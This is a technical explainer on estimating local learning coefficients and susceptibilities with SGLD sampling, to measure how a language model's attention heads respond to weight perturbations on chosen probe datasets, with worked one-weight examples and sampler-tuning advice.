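# Measuring How a Trained Model's Loss on Chosen Datasets Responds When Its Weights Are Perturbed

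## What is perturbed, what is measured and why

Researchers can study a trained neural network by slightly changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and measuring how its error changes on a chosen body of text, such as program code or court opinions. If small changes to one part of the network make its predictions of code much worse but barely affect its predictions of news stories, that is evidence, though not proof, that the part has specialized in code. The mathematics comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Much of the work on language models comes from the research group Timaeus and its collaborators at the University of Melbourne.

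These measurements typically address narrow questions, such as whether one of two similar components in a model matters more for code. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, examined a small language model with about 3 million weights and sixteen components called attention heads. Two of the heads, 1:6 and 1:7, do the same kind of job, and a measure of each head's complexity gave nearly identical values on ordinary training text. When Wang and colleagues repeated the measurement on code, the value for head 1:6 was well above that for 1:7.

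### Loss, heads and the loss surface

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. After each token it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The model of Wang and colleagues chooses among 5,000 possible tokens and reads up to 1,024 at a time. Its loss on a single prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed: 0 for a certain and correct prediction, about 0.7 for a probability of one half, about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Averaging over every position in $n$ sampled texts of $K$ tokens each gives the empirical loss

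$$L_n(w)=\frac{1}{n(K-1)}\sum_{i\le n}\;\sum_{k<K}\Big[-\log p\big(t^i_{k+1}\mid t^i_1,\dots,t^i_k,\,w\big)\Big],$$

where $t^i_k$ is the $k$-th token of text $i$ and $w$ stands for all the weights together. Training is a long series of small steps, each of which changes $w$ in the direction that lowers the loss on a fresh batch of text. The weights at the end are the trained weights, $w^*$.

Attention heads are parts of the transformer, the standard design for language models. At each position, a head gathers information from some of the earlier tokens, which the model uses in its prediction. Heads 1:6 and 1:7 are induction heads, which continue a sequence by copying what followed the same token earlier. If "Okonkwo" followed "Judge" earlier in a document, an induction head makes "Okonkwo" more likely after the next "Judge". Each head has its own block of weights, so an investigator can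 perturb one head and keep the rest of the network's weights fixed.

If a network had only two weights, each pair of values would be a point on a map, and the loss at that point would be its height. These heights form a landscape called the loss surface. Training moves the weights downhill and stops somewhere low. A real network has millions of dimensions instead of two, but the same description applies. Everything below relies on the fact that a different dataset gives a different landscape over the same map.

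The loss at $w^*$ is the height of that landscape at a single point, so it cannot settle the question about the two heads. Comparing the model's loss on code with its loss on prose shows how well the whole model predicts each kind of text, but it doesn't isolate either head. Equal loss also doesn't imply the same mechanism. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that two networks can perform equally well on the training data while computing their answers in essentially different ways, and then behave differently on new data.

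Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, trained the same image classifier (ResNet18) with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum settings. Most runs reached a training loss of about zero, so they could be distinguished by the shape of the loss surface around the trained weights but not by the loss itself. The runs that were simpler by this measure were also more accurate on test images.

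We therefore want to know which nearby weights would do about as well as the trained ones. Predicting code constrains a head's weights only loosely if many different settings predict it as well as the trained setting does, and tightly if almost every change makes code harder to predict. Wang and colleagues liken this to ablation, which deletes a component's output to see what the model loses, but here the damage is a small, typical change to the weights.

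A head that tolerates many small changes to its weights can still be important. In the same model, the heads that follow simple rules such as induction or bracket matching scored lower than the heads that memorize many common word sequences, yet deleting an induction head does real harm. The measurement is closer to how much detail the weights hold about a given text than to how much the model's performance depends on the head.

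Plotting the loss surface is a poor shortcut. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a random low-dimensional slice almost always looks like an ordinary bowl. It misses the degenerate directions, along which the weights can move with little or no change in loss. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives at $w^*$, does only somewhat better. Its trace measures curvature and ignores the flat directions. Its rank reveals how many directions are flat to second order, but doesn't distinguish a direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power from one in which it never rises. Degenerate directions are common. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for a standard class of feedforward networks, the Hessian is degenerate at every set of weights that reproduces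 the true distribution.

### Sampling the weights around the trained ones

Some rule has to fix what counts as a nearby weight setting that does about as well. The usual rule is a probability distribution over weights, the local posterior:

$$p(w \mid w^*,\beta,\gamma)\;\propto\;\exp\Big\{-n\beta L_n(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big\}.$$

A setting of the weights is likely under this distribution if its loss is low and it is close to $w^*$. Three numbers control how much low loss counts relative to closeness.

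The sample size $n$ is the number of texts that the loss represents. A larger $n$ increases the penalty for a given rise in average loss, and the inverse temperature $\beta$ scales that penalty. The higher $\beta$ is, the more the distribution concentrates on weights with low loss. Since $n$ and $\beta$ enter only as a product, changing $\beta$ in effect resizes the dataset, and Hoogland and colleagues note that $\beta=2$ would amount to updating twice on every sample. The localization strength $\gamma$ controls how strongly the distribution is held near $w^*$. Without this term, the samples could drift to a distant low-loss region that belongs, in effect, to a different model. Lau and colleagues introduced it as a substitute for a hard boundary around $w^*$, which is difficult to enforce while sampling. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) treats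 the term as ad hoc and estimates local volume by another method.

Nobody can write out this distribution for millions of weights, but it is possible to draw approximate samples from it. The standard tool is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. Starting from $w^*$, the sampler repeatedly changes the weights by

$$\Delta w=\frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big[-n\beta\,\nabla L_B(w)+\gamma\,(w^*-w)\Big]+\mathcal N(0,\epsilon),$$

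where $L_B$ is the loss on a small random batch of text and $\epsilon$ is the step size. The first term in the bracket is ordinary gradient descent and the second pulls the weights back towards $w^*$. The last term is random noise with variance $\epsilon$ in every weight, and it stops the process from simply settling at the bottom. A step costs roughly as much as a step of training, which makes the method affordable for large networks, though a badly chosen step size or $\gamma$ can ruin the samples.

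### The local learning coefficient

The samples feed an estimate of one number, the local learning coefficient (LLC). Its definition involves no sampling. Let $L$ be the population loss, the average over the whole data distribution instead of $n$ texts drawn from it. Suppose the loss may exceed $L(w^*)$ by less than some amount $t$, and let $V(t)$ be the volume of the weights near $w^*$ that stay within this limit. As $t$ shrinks, so does the volume, and singular learning theory gives the form of the decline:

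$$V(t)\approx c\,t^{\lambda}(-\log t)^{m-1}.$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $m$ is a positive whole number (often 1, in which case the logarithm drops out) and the exponent $\lambda=\lambda(w^*)$ is the LLC. An equivalent definition is

$$\lambda(w^*)=-\lim_{t\to 0}\log_2\frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)}.$$

This version can be interpreted in bits, since singling out half of a region takes one bit, a quarter takes two, and so on. The LLC is therefore the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights precisely enough to halve the remaining error.

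Two examples from Lau and colleagues illustrate this. If the loss is $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the permitted region is a disc with area proportional to $t$. Halving $t$ halves the area, so $\lambda=1$. If the loss is $w_1^2w_2^4$, the area scales as $t^{1/4}$. Halving $t$ leaves 84% of the area, which takes only a quarter of a bit, so $\lambda=\tfrac14$. When the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each weight, each quadratic term adds $\tfrac12$ to $\lambda$, each fourth-power term adds $\tfrac14$, and an unused weight adds nothing. A network with 3 million weights and no degeneracy would have an LLC of 1.5 million.

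By this definition, the steepness of the bowl does not affect $\lambda$. For a given $t$, the interval is ten times narrower for the loss $100w^2$ than for $w^2$, but halving $t$ shrinks both intervals by the same factor, and both losses have $\lambda=\tfrac12$. Hoogland and colleagues therefore warn against thinking of a low LLC as a broad basin, though Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use that picture for illustration.

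To estimate the LLC, one multiplies the average rise in loss over the local posterior by $n\beta$:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb E\big[L_n(w)\big]-L_n(w^*)\Big).$$

In practice, the average is over the SGLD samples. If $n\beta$ is 30, the trained weights have a loss of 3.0 and the sampled weights have an average loss of 3.5, the estimate is $30 \times (3.5 - 3.0) = 15$.

The rate at which the volume shrinks can be calculated from an average height. If $V(t)$ grows as $t^\lambda$, the amount of weight space at height $t$ above the minimum is proportional to $t^{\lambda-1}$. The posterior multiplies this by $e^{-n\beta t}$, so the average height is exactly $\lambda/(n\beta)$, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives $\lambda$. Murfet and colleagues describe the same relation in terms of temperature, with the expected total loss rising at a rate of about $\lambda$ as the temperature $1/\beta$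 increases. Lau and colleagues set $\beta=1/\log n$, but the theory allows other values, and Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, report that the sampler often behaves better with them.

That derivation leaves out $\gamma$, and the omission matters more than the tidy formula suggests. Take a single weight with loss $aw^2$. With the localization penalty included, its contribution to the estimate is not $\tfrac12$ but

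$$\frac12\cdot\frac{2n\beta a}{2n\beta a+\gamma}.$$

Wang and colleagues used $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=200$. At those settings, a direction with $a$ around 3.3 contributes half of what it should to the LLC estimate, and a much shallower one contributes almost nothing. The estimate therefore depends somewhat on curvature at realistic settings, although the LLC itself does not. A low estimate can reflect shallow directions as well as degenerate ones.

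The theory behind the coefficient estimates assumes that $w^*$ is a local minimum of the population loss and, as *From Global to Local* (2025) spells out, that no equally low point nearby is more degenerate. Nobody can check either condition for a trained transformer. The best direct test of the estimates uses deep linear networks, an artificial case where the true coefficients are known. Lau and colleagues found the estimates accurate for such networks with up to 100 million weights, even when $w^*$ came from ordinary training.

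The true LLCs of language models are unknown, so estimates cannot be checked against them. Wang and colleagues say they cannot guarantee the values for transformers, but they have reason to believe that if one head's estimate is higher than another's, its true coefficient is too. That seems a fair working assumption for heads measured under identical settings, but a weak one otherwise. Scale is less of an obstacle, since *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites LLC estimates for models with up to 6.9 billion weights. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says the evidence that the estimates are meaningful is still mostly retrospective, because researchers match changes in the LLC during training to events they already know about and have yet to predict one.

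### How probe data relate to training data

Every dataset has its own loss surface, so the LLC at one fixed $w^*$ depends on the data and can be measured for code in particular. Baker and colleagues call a data source chosen for this purpose a probe distribution, and a collection of them a probe set. These probes are datasets that nobody trains anything on, whereas in most interpretability research a probe is a small classifier trained to read information out of a network's activations.

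The interpretation of a result depends on how the probe data relate to the training data. In the first of three cases, the probe is a subset of the training mixture. Most published probe data are of this kind, largely because of the Pile, a public text collection from 2020 that includes GitHub code, court opinions, patents and corporate emails, among other sources. Baker and colleagues drew probes from 13 of its subsets to study a model trained on a filtered selection of the Pile. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used 60,000 token sequences from each of 13 Pile subsets to study Pythia-14M, one of a family of models trained on the Pile. With such probes, it makes sense to say that a head formed in response to code, because the model was trained on code.

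Even so, $w^*$ need not be a minimum of the loss on code. Training minimizes the combined loss on all the sources, and at a minimum of that loss the slopes of the separate losses cancel out but need not each be zero. Some nearby weights will usually have a lower loss on code than the trained ones and a higher loss on something else.

A probe can also be a shifted version of the training mixture. If $q$ is the training distribution and $q'$ is, say, legal text, the shifted distribution is $(1-h)q+hq'$ for some small $h$. Baker and colleagues used $h=0.1$, so one text in ten was drawn from $q'$. When $q'$ is already part of the training data, as it mostly was in their work, the shift changes only the proportions of the mixture.

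The last possibility is that the probe data was absent from training. Training then did not push the weights towards a low loss on the probe, so a strong response from some head can only mean that the head is carrying over what it learned from other data.

Published work does not always make clear which case applies. Wang and colleagues also measured their model on several human languages and on TinyStories, a set of short synthetic stories, but did not state which of these were missing from the training data. The Pile cannot contain TinyStories, which dates from 2023, but it may well contain similar stories. The code that separated heads 1:6 and 1:7 is harder to classify. It came from CodeParrot, a collection of GitHub files that is separate from the Pile but closely resembles one slice of it and may share files with that slice.

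## Choosing the measurement: which data guide the perturbation and which are scored

When Wang and colleagues measured heads 1:6 and 1:7 on code, the gradient of the loss on code steered the sampler and so determined which perturbations were likely. They also averaged this loss over those perturbations. An investigator can instead let the training data determine the likely perturbations and use code only to score them, which can give a very different result for the same head.

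Researchers use four arrangements:

| Arrangement | What determines the perturbations | Quantity recorded | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe-guided sampling | The loss on the probe data | The rise in that same loss | How precisely must these weights be set to predict the probe data this well? |
| Training-guided sampling | The training loss | The probe loss, as an average rise or a covariance | Among changes that the training data tolerate, which ones help or hurt on the probe data? |
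| Fixed noise | Random draws of a chosen size | The change in probe loss or in outputs | How much does a random disturbance of this size upset predictions on the probe data? |
| Curvature at a point | Nothing, since the weights stay at $w^*$ | Second derivatives of the probe loss | How sharply does the probe loss bend at $w^*$? |

The data-refined LLC uses probe-guided sampling, while susceptibilities use training-guided sampling. The two kinds of sampling can give very different answers, even for a model with one weight.

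### An example with one weight

This example is constructed. Let $x$ be the displacement of a single weight from its trained value, and suppose that a loss near that value is

$$L(x)=L(0)+s\,x+\tfrac12 c\,x^2,$$

with slope $s$ and curvature $c$. (Curvature here means the second derivative, so $c$ is twice the coefficient $a$ in the formula for $aw^2$ above.) With $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=200$, the settings of Wang and colleagues, the local posterior is a normal distribution with

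$$\text{mean}=-\frac{30\,s}{30\,c+200},\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{1}{30\,c+200}.$$

In the first case, the loss has no slope. If the curvature is 20, the variance is $1/800$, the average rise in loss is $\tfrac12\cdot20/800=0.0125$, and the LLC estimate is $30\times0.0125=0.375$. If the curvature is 1, the variance is $1/230$, the average rise is $\tfrac12/230\approx0.00217$, and the estimate is 0.065. Without the localization penalty ($\gamma=0$), the variances are $1/600$ and $1/30$. The average rise is $1/60$ in both cases and both estimates equal the true coefficient, 0.5, so the whole gap between 0.375 and 0.065 comes from the penalty.

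Now let the training loss have curvature 20 and no slope, as it should at a minimum, and let the probe loss have slope 1 and curvature 1 at the same point. Under probe-guided sampling, the mean displacement is $-30/230\approx-0.130$ and the mean squared displacement is $1/230+0.130^2\approx0.0214$. The scaled rise in the probe loss is therefore

$$30\times\big(-0.1304+\tfrac12\times0.0214\big)\approx-3.6.$$

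Under training-guided sampling, the mean displacement is 0 and the mean squared displacement is $1/800$. The slope averages out, which leaves

$$30\times\big(0+\tfrac12\times\tfrac1{800}\big)\approx0.019.$$

Both calculations use the same probe loss and trained weight, and differ only in the data that guided the sampler. The second number isn't an LLC, however, because the formula that turns an average rise into a coefficient assumes that the loss being averaged is the one the sampler follows.

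### When the probe loss slopes at the trained weights

A learning coefficient cannot be negative, so $-3.6$ does not measure complexity. Wang and colleagues define the data-refined LLC only when $w^*$ has a neighbourhood in which the probe loss is never lower than at $w^*$. If the probe loss slopes at $w^*$, no such neighbourhood exists and the coefficient is undefined. The estimator still returns a number, because the sampler moves downhill and records how far the loss fell.

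With curvature 1, the estimate turns negative once the slope exceeds about 0.13, but smaller slopes are more of a worry because they leave no visible sign. A slope of 0.1 gives an estimate of 0.029, which looks plausible but is less than half the 0.065 that the same curvature gives without a slope. A reader would attribute the low value to degeneracy. In this quadratic setting a slope can only lower the estimate, so a high data-refined LLC is safer evidence than a low one. A gap between two heads' estimates could still arise because the probe loss slopes more steeply in the weights of one of them.

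Holding the sampler closer to $w^*$ does not fix this. Raising $\gamma$ to $2{,}000$ shrinks the estimate from $-3.6$ to about $-0.43$, which is still negative, and also reduces the legitimate estimate for curvature 20 from 0.375 to 0.115. Removing the penalty altogether moves the negative estimate to $-14.5$.

A better precaution before sampling is to compute the gradient $g$ of the probe loss at $w^*$, restricted to the component under study. If the loss is roughly quadratic with no downward curvature, this gradient lowers the estimate by at most $(n\beta)^2\lVert g\rVert^2/\gamma$, which is $4.5\lVert g\rVert^2$ at the settings above. If this bound is small compared with the differences between heads, probe-guided sampling is reasonable. Estimating $g$ takes a large sample of text, because noise in a small batch inflates its length.

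Negative estimates also arise when a badly set step size lets the sampler fall into a separate state with lower loss. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) reports this at critical points with relatively high loss. The remedy was to tune the step size for each group of critical points, run ten chains at each point, and discard any chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the starting point. Lau and colleagues removed negative and diverging runs by hand from their image-classifier experiments and found them too rare to alter the curves.

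Discarding chains makes sense when a few have escaped. But in the one-weight example, about 98% of the samples lie below the starting loss, and every chain of reasonable length would fail the 5% rule. The investigator should then change the measurement, because keeping whichever chains look best would hide the problem.

Probe-guided sampling is the right choice for measuring how much detail the weights hold about a dataset, provided $w^*$ is close to a minimum of the loss on that dataset. The training distribution is the clearest case. A source that makes up much of the training mixture may also qualify, but a rare or absent source needs the gradient check.

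A compromise is to use a mixture, such as nine tenths training data and one tenth probe data, both to guide and to score the perturbation. In the one-weight example, this mixed loss has slope 0.1 and curvature 18.1. The estimate is 0.358, a sensible value slightly below the 0.375 for the training data alone. Baker and colleagues favour mixtures with a small share of probe data because $w^*$ is less likely to be near a minimum of the probe loss the more the probe differs from the training data. They also show that the change in the refined LLC, divided by the share of probe data, is closely related to a susceptibility.

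### Letting the training data guide the sampler

Training-guided sampling avoids the downhill problem because the sampler never follows the probe gradient. The slope of the probe loss still affects the loss measured at each sample, but in the example these effects cancel on average because positive and negative displacements are equally likely. They may not cancel in a real network, whose local posterior need not be symmetric.

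Even with perfect symmetry, the cancellation takes many samples. In the example, a typical displacement is 0.035, so with slope 1 each draw moves the probe loss by about that much, while the average rise to be detected is 0.000625. Averaging 3,200 independent draws would only reduce the noise to the size of that rise. A head with thousands of weights is easier if the slopes act independently, because the small rises add up across weights while the slope terms partly cancel. Comparing several chains is still worthwhile before interpreting a small average.

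The average rise and the covariance are not interchangeable scores because they weight directions differently, although the slope drops out of both in the one-weight example. Baker and colleagues use the covariance between the training loss, with only one component's weights varying, and the change in loss on the probe data, as derived in the later discussion of susceptibilities.

Suppose that a second weight has no effect on the training loss at all. Only the localization penalty restrains it, so its variance is $1/200$, four times that of the weight with training curvature 20. For a given probe curvature, the average rise in probe loss therefore counts this free direction four times as heavily. The covariance ignores it, because the training loss does not vary there and so nothing can covary with it. For a fixed probe curvature, the covariance is proportional to

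$$\frac{c}{(n\beta c+\gamma)^2},$$

where $c$ is the training curvature. This is zero when $c=0$, peaks at $c=\gamma/n\beta\approx6.7$ and then falls again. An investigator who wants to find weights that the probe data use and the training data leave free should look at the average rise. The covariance is better for finding weights that matter to both.

Baker and colleagues warn against comparing the size of responses across datasets. The scale of a data shift is arbitrary, and a dataset very different from the training mixture can produce larger responses simply because the shift is larger. Comparing heads on the same dataset is safer than ranking datasets for one head.

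Training-guided sampling also takes less compute when there are many probe datasets, because the same draws serve all of them. Probe-guided sampling needs a fresh set of draws for each pair of component and dataset, so 16 heads and 13 datasets would take 208 sets instead of 16. For training-guided sampling, Baker and colleagues estimate the compute at one checkpoint as $mC(T+kF)$, where $m$ is the number of components, $C$ the number of draws (in the hundreds), $T$ the compute for a training step, $k$ the number of probe datasets and $F$ the compute for evaluating the model once. They put the cost of susceptibilities for all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B at about \$5,000 for a single checkpoint.

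The choice of guiding data sometimes hardly matters. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* proves that two SGLD chains guided by different data stay close with high probability if they share a starting point and random noise, and if the model's gradients are nearly the same on both data distributions. The theorem also requires $n\beta M<\gamma$, where $M$ bounds how fast the gradient can change. At $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=200$, the guarantee applies only where the curvature stays below about 6.7, which excludes the weight with curvature 20. Code and prose are also unlikely to produce nearly identical gradients.

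### Random noise of a fixed size

An investigator can also skip the sampler and add random noise to the weights. If the noise is small and has variance $\sigma^2$ in every weight, the average rise in the probe loss is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the probe loss and its trace $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The slope cancels on average, and no chain has to settle. The arrangement suits questions about a known disturbance, such as rounding the weights to fewer digits, and it is a cheap baseline for the sampled measurements. It treats every direction alike, however, including directions in which a small change ruins the model on all data.

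Arpit (2026), in *TPV*, scores the model's outputs instead of its loss. Test prediction variance (TPV) is the average squared change in the output $f$ when the weights move by a small random amount $\delta w$:

$$\mathrm{TPV}=\mathbb E\,\lVert f_{w^*+\delta w}(x)-f_{w^*}(x)\rVert^2\approx\mathrm{Tr}(H_{\text{eff}}\,C).$$

Here $C$ is the covariance of the noise, and $H_{\text{eff}}$ is the average of $J(x)^\top J(x)$ over inputs $x$, where $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The choice of inputs enters the calculation through $H_{\text{eff}}$, and the choice of perturbations enters through $C$. The calculation uses neither labels nor the slope of the loss, so TPV cannot distinguish a change that makes predictions worse from one that makes them better.

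Arpit proves that in very wide networks, with equal noise in every direction, TPV on the training inputs approaches TPV on test inputs from the same distribution. In 324 synthetic configurations, the two values were close across more than five orders of magnitude, even for networks one unit wide. This helps someone who has no test set, but it doesn't let them infer a model's sensitivity on code from its sensitivity on news, because those inputs come from different distributions.

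The same formula covers noise that depends on the training data. When $\delta w$ is the smallest change that fits random errors in the training labels, Arpit finds that TPV comes mostly from directions that the training data constrain poorly and that strongly affect predictions on the test inputs. Training-guided sampling detects nearly the same thing when it scores an average rise in loss. The choice of $C$ therefore separates fixed noise from training-guided sampling.

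Equal noise in all directions is itself a choice. Kiselev and Grabovoy (2026), in *Curvature-Aligned Probing for Local Loss-Landscape Stabilization*, make the distribution of perturbations part of the definition of what they measure. They study how the loss surface changes when one example joins a training set of $k$ examples:

$$L_{k+1}(w)-L_k(w)=\frac{1}{k+1}\big(\ell_{k+1}(w)-L_k(w)\big),$$

where $\ell_{k+1}$ is the loss on the new example. Apart from the factor in front, the right-hand side is the same kind of difference that Baker and colleagues score for a per-token susceptibility, the loss on one item minus the average loss.

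Kiselev and Grabovoy compare three ways of measuring this difference: at $w^*$ alone, as an average of its square over equal noise in all directions, and as the same average over noise confined to the $D$ directions in which the training loss curves most. Under a local quadratic model, the bounds for both averages are of order $1/k^2$, but with confined noise the constant depends on $D$ instead of the total number of weights. On a small part of a transformer's weight space, the two averages agreed to within numerical noise. Some of that agreement may be automatic, because both averages include the difference at $w^*$ regardless of the perturbations.

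Curvature-aligned noise moves the weights only in the directions where the training loss curves most, which are the directions where the local posterior moves them least. This makes it a good way to study the features that dominate the training loss, but a poor first choice for finding a part of the model that specializes in a rare kind of data. Suppose that code makes up 5% of the training data, and that one direction has curvature 20 on code and none on anything else. Its curvature in the training loss is then only 1, so a search restricted to the directions of highest curvature could miss it.

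The size of the noise, like its direction, is hard to interpret. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million weights each, using eight random seeds and four conditions. In three of the conditions, they replaced one row of text in one batch at step 200 of 9,536. They then measured how far the final weights were from those of an otherwise identical run. The distance reached 44.1% of the distance between runs with different seeds.

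Behaviour had hardly changed. Speck and Shepard evaluated the loss on held-out text at 21 points along the straight line between the two sets of weights and recorded its largest departure from linear interpolation between the losses at the two ends. This loss barrier was only 3.0% of the barrier between different seeds, and they detected no difference in held-out loss between their two main conditions. Training had produced these displacements, so random noise of the same length would probably do far more damage. The difficulty with using distance to compare perturbations is that noise of equal length does not disturb two heads equally, so fixed-noise comparisons should at least report how much each perturbation raises the training loss.

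### Curvature at a single point

The last option is to leave the weights unchanged and compute the second derivatives of each loss. In the one-weight example, these are 20 for the training loss and 1 for the probe loss, and the slope doesn't affect them. When noise is small, this method gives the same information as adding equal noise in every direction, without the randomness of sampling. It misses any effects beyond second order.

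Wang and colleagues tested three such measures on the model whose heads they had studied. They estimated the Hessian trace from products $v^\top Hv$, where $v$ is a vector of random signs, using 100 data samples and 50 random vectors. This took about as much compute as an LLC estimate and needed much less tuning. They compared the measures over five stages of training, in which the model learned common word pairs, then learned multigrams, then formed the heads that support induction, then learned induction itself, and finally settled.

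For the whole model, the Hessian trace showed the end of the first stage and the start of the fourth, but did not separate the second stage from the third. After the fourth stage, the trace kept rising while the LLC mostly levelled off. For single heads, the trace partly separated the types, although head 1:6 could be mistaken for a multigram head. At the end of training, the order of the heads by trace was much the same as their order by refined LLC.

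Some of that agreement is expected if many directions have curvature well below $\gamma/n\beta$. Each such direction contributes roughly $\tfrac{n\beta}{2\gamma}$ times its curvature to the LLC estimate, or 0.075 times at the settings above, so the estimate is then partly a rescaled Hessian trace.

The Hessian trace was much noisier on code. It did not respond to most stage boundaries and seemed to provide no information beyond the trace on ordinary text. Wang and colleagues call this result inconclusive because some earlier runs with less computation were less noisy, which suggests a possible fault in the method. The trace therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the difference they found between heads 1:6 and 1:7 on code.

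The Fisher information matrix replaces second derivatives with products of gradients, averaged over text that the model generates. Its trace changed in much the same way as the Hessian trace but was noisier, and Wang and colleagues computed it only for the whole model. This version cannot use a probe dataset, because the model generates all the text. One could instead take the contexts from the probe data and sample only the next token from the model, but Wang and colleagues did not try this.

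The Hessian rank is better justified in theory, since half the rank is a lower bound on the LLC, but computing it requires a threshold below which curvatures count as zero. Wang and colleagues tried a fixed threshold of 500 and an adaptive one set at 7% of the largest curvature at each checkpoint. The fixed threshold gave a curve that somewhat resembled the Hessian trace but barely moved early in training, and the adaptive one gave a curve they could not interpret. They judged these results inconclusive too, and did not compute the rank for separate heads or datasets.

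The comparison favours refined LLCs, but it covers one small architecture, and its standard was a set of stage boundaries that Hoogland and colleagues had found using the LLC itself. A measure that missed a boundary was therefore penalised partly for disagreeing with the LLC.

A stronger objection to curvature is that it depends on which weights the network uses to represent its function. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, dividing one layer's weights by a positive number and multiplying the next layer's by the same number changes the curvatures but not the outputs. The two weight matrices that determine which positions an attention head attends to can be rescaled in a similar way. Lau and colleagues rescaled a small ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and their LLC estimates stayed constant, though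 they had to adjust the sampler's step sizes by hand to match the rescaling.

A strong localization penalty reduces that advantage. If the constructed weight with curvature 20 is written in units $\sqrt{20}$ times smaller, its curvature becomes 1, and its LLC estimate with $\gamma=200$ falls from 0.375 to 0.065 even though the function is the same. An investigator should therefore check whether two heads' weights differ in scale before attributing a gap between the heads to the data. The Hessian trace is useful for that check and for a quick first ranking of heads, but on its own it is weak evidence of specialization.

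## Setting the sampler and recognising failed estimates

A badly set sampler usually still returns a number, often a plausible one. The following procedure is for one component of one checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights).

1. Choose the component, such as one attention head, and the data that will guide the sampler. Compute the loss at $w^*$ on a fixed set of batches.
2. Project every update onto the component. This means setting the gradient, the pull towards $w^*$ and the noise to zero for all weights outside it.
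3. Choose $n\beta$ and $\gamma$, and keep them the same for every component in the comparison.
4. Try step sizes about a factor of three apart in short runs, and pick one from a range over which the estimate hardly changes.
5. Run several chains from $w^*$, each with its own noise and batches.
6. Plot the loss along each chain and discard the early draws if the loss is still drifting there.
7. At each remaining draw, record the loss on the guiding data and on any probe datasets.
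8. Average the results. For an LLC, subtract the loss at $w^*$ and multiply by $n\beta$. Keep the separate result from each chain.

Published settings vary widely. The table below includes those of *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which estimated LLCs for whole Pythia models.

| Work | Measurement | Step size | $n\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Batch | Chains | Draws per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
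| Wang and colleagues | Refined LLC, 3M weights | 0.001 | 30 | 200 | not listed | 4 | 200, none discarded |
| Baker and colleagues | Susceptibility to a dataset, 3M weights | 0.001 | 30 | 300 | 64 | 4 | 200 |
| Baker and colleagues | Per-token susceptibility, 3M weights | 0.001 | 30 | 300 | 16 | 4 | 100 |
| Gordon and colleagues | Per-token susceptibility, 14M to 1.4B weights | 0.00001, rescaled for each weight | 3 or 10 | 300 | 16 | 4 | 100, with 55 to 200 steps between draws |
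| *Compressibility Measures Complexity* | LLC, 14M to 6.9B weights | 0.001 down to 0.000003 | 30 | 300 | 32 | 4 | 200, or 100 from 1B weights up |

### What each setting does to the answer

The one-weight example from the previous section shows the effect of the step size $\epsilon$. If the guiding loss has curvature $c$ and no slope, the total pull towards $w^*$ has strength $K=n\beta c+\gamma$. Each step multiplies the displacement by $1-\epsilon K/2$ and adds noise of variance $\epsilon$. The chain therefore settles at a variance of

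$$\frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\epsilon K/4}$$

instead of the correct $1/K$. At Wang and colleagues' settings, a weight with curvature 20 has $K=800$, so its variance is 25% too high and its LLC estimate rises from 0.375 to 0.469. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, checked this inflation on the loss $u^2$, whose true coefficient is 0.5. At one step size the theory predicts an estimate of 0.526, and the sampler gave 0.528.

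Once $K$ exceeds $4/\epsilon$, the displacement grows at every step and the chain diverges. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and the other settings unchanged, this happens at curvatures above about 127. Wang and colleagues found curvatures of up to about 5,000 in their whole model during training. The curvature for a single head may be much lower, but it is worth checking. A real loss is not quadratic far from $w^*$, so a chain can also stay bounded while sampling from the wrong distribution.

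If the step size $\epsilon$ is too small, the chain hardly moves. The influence of its starting point takes roughly $2/(\epsilon K)$ steps to fade, which is longest in the shallow directions, where $K$ is close to $\gamma$. With $\gamma=200$, that is 10 steps at $\epsilon=0.001$ and 1,000 steps at $\epsilon=0.00001$. In the first case, keeping all the early draws from a 200-step chain lowers the average variance in those directions by only about 2%. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) warns that a chain with too small a step may freeze, leaving the LLC estimate near zero.

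This could be a serious problem for the largest models in the table. For Pythia-6.9B, $2/(\epsilon\gamma)$ is about 2,200 steps, but each chain ran for only 100. Under the plain SGLD update, the variance in shallow directions, averaged over the chain, would be less than 5% of its settled value. For Pythia-14M, $2/(\epsilon\gamma)$ is 7 steps, and the chains ran for 200. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* reports estimates in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights and calls these values unrealistic. Short chains may be part of the reason. The paper compares checkpoints of the same model under fixed settings, which is safer than comparing models of different sizes.

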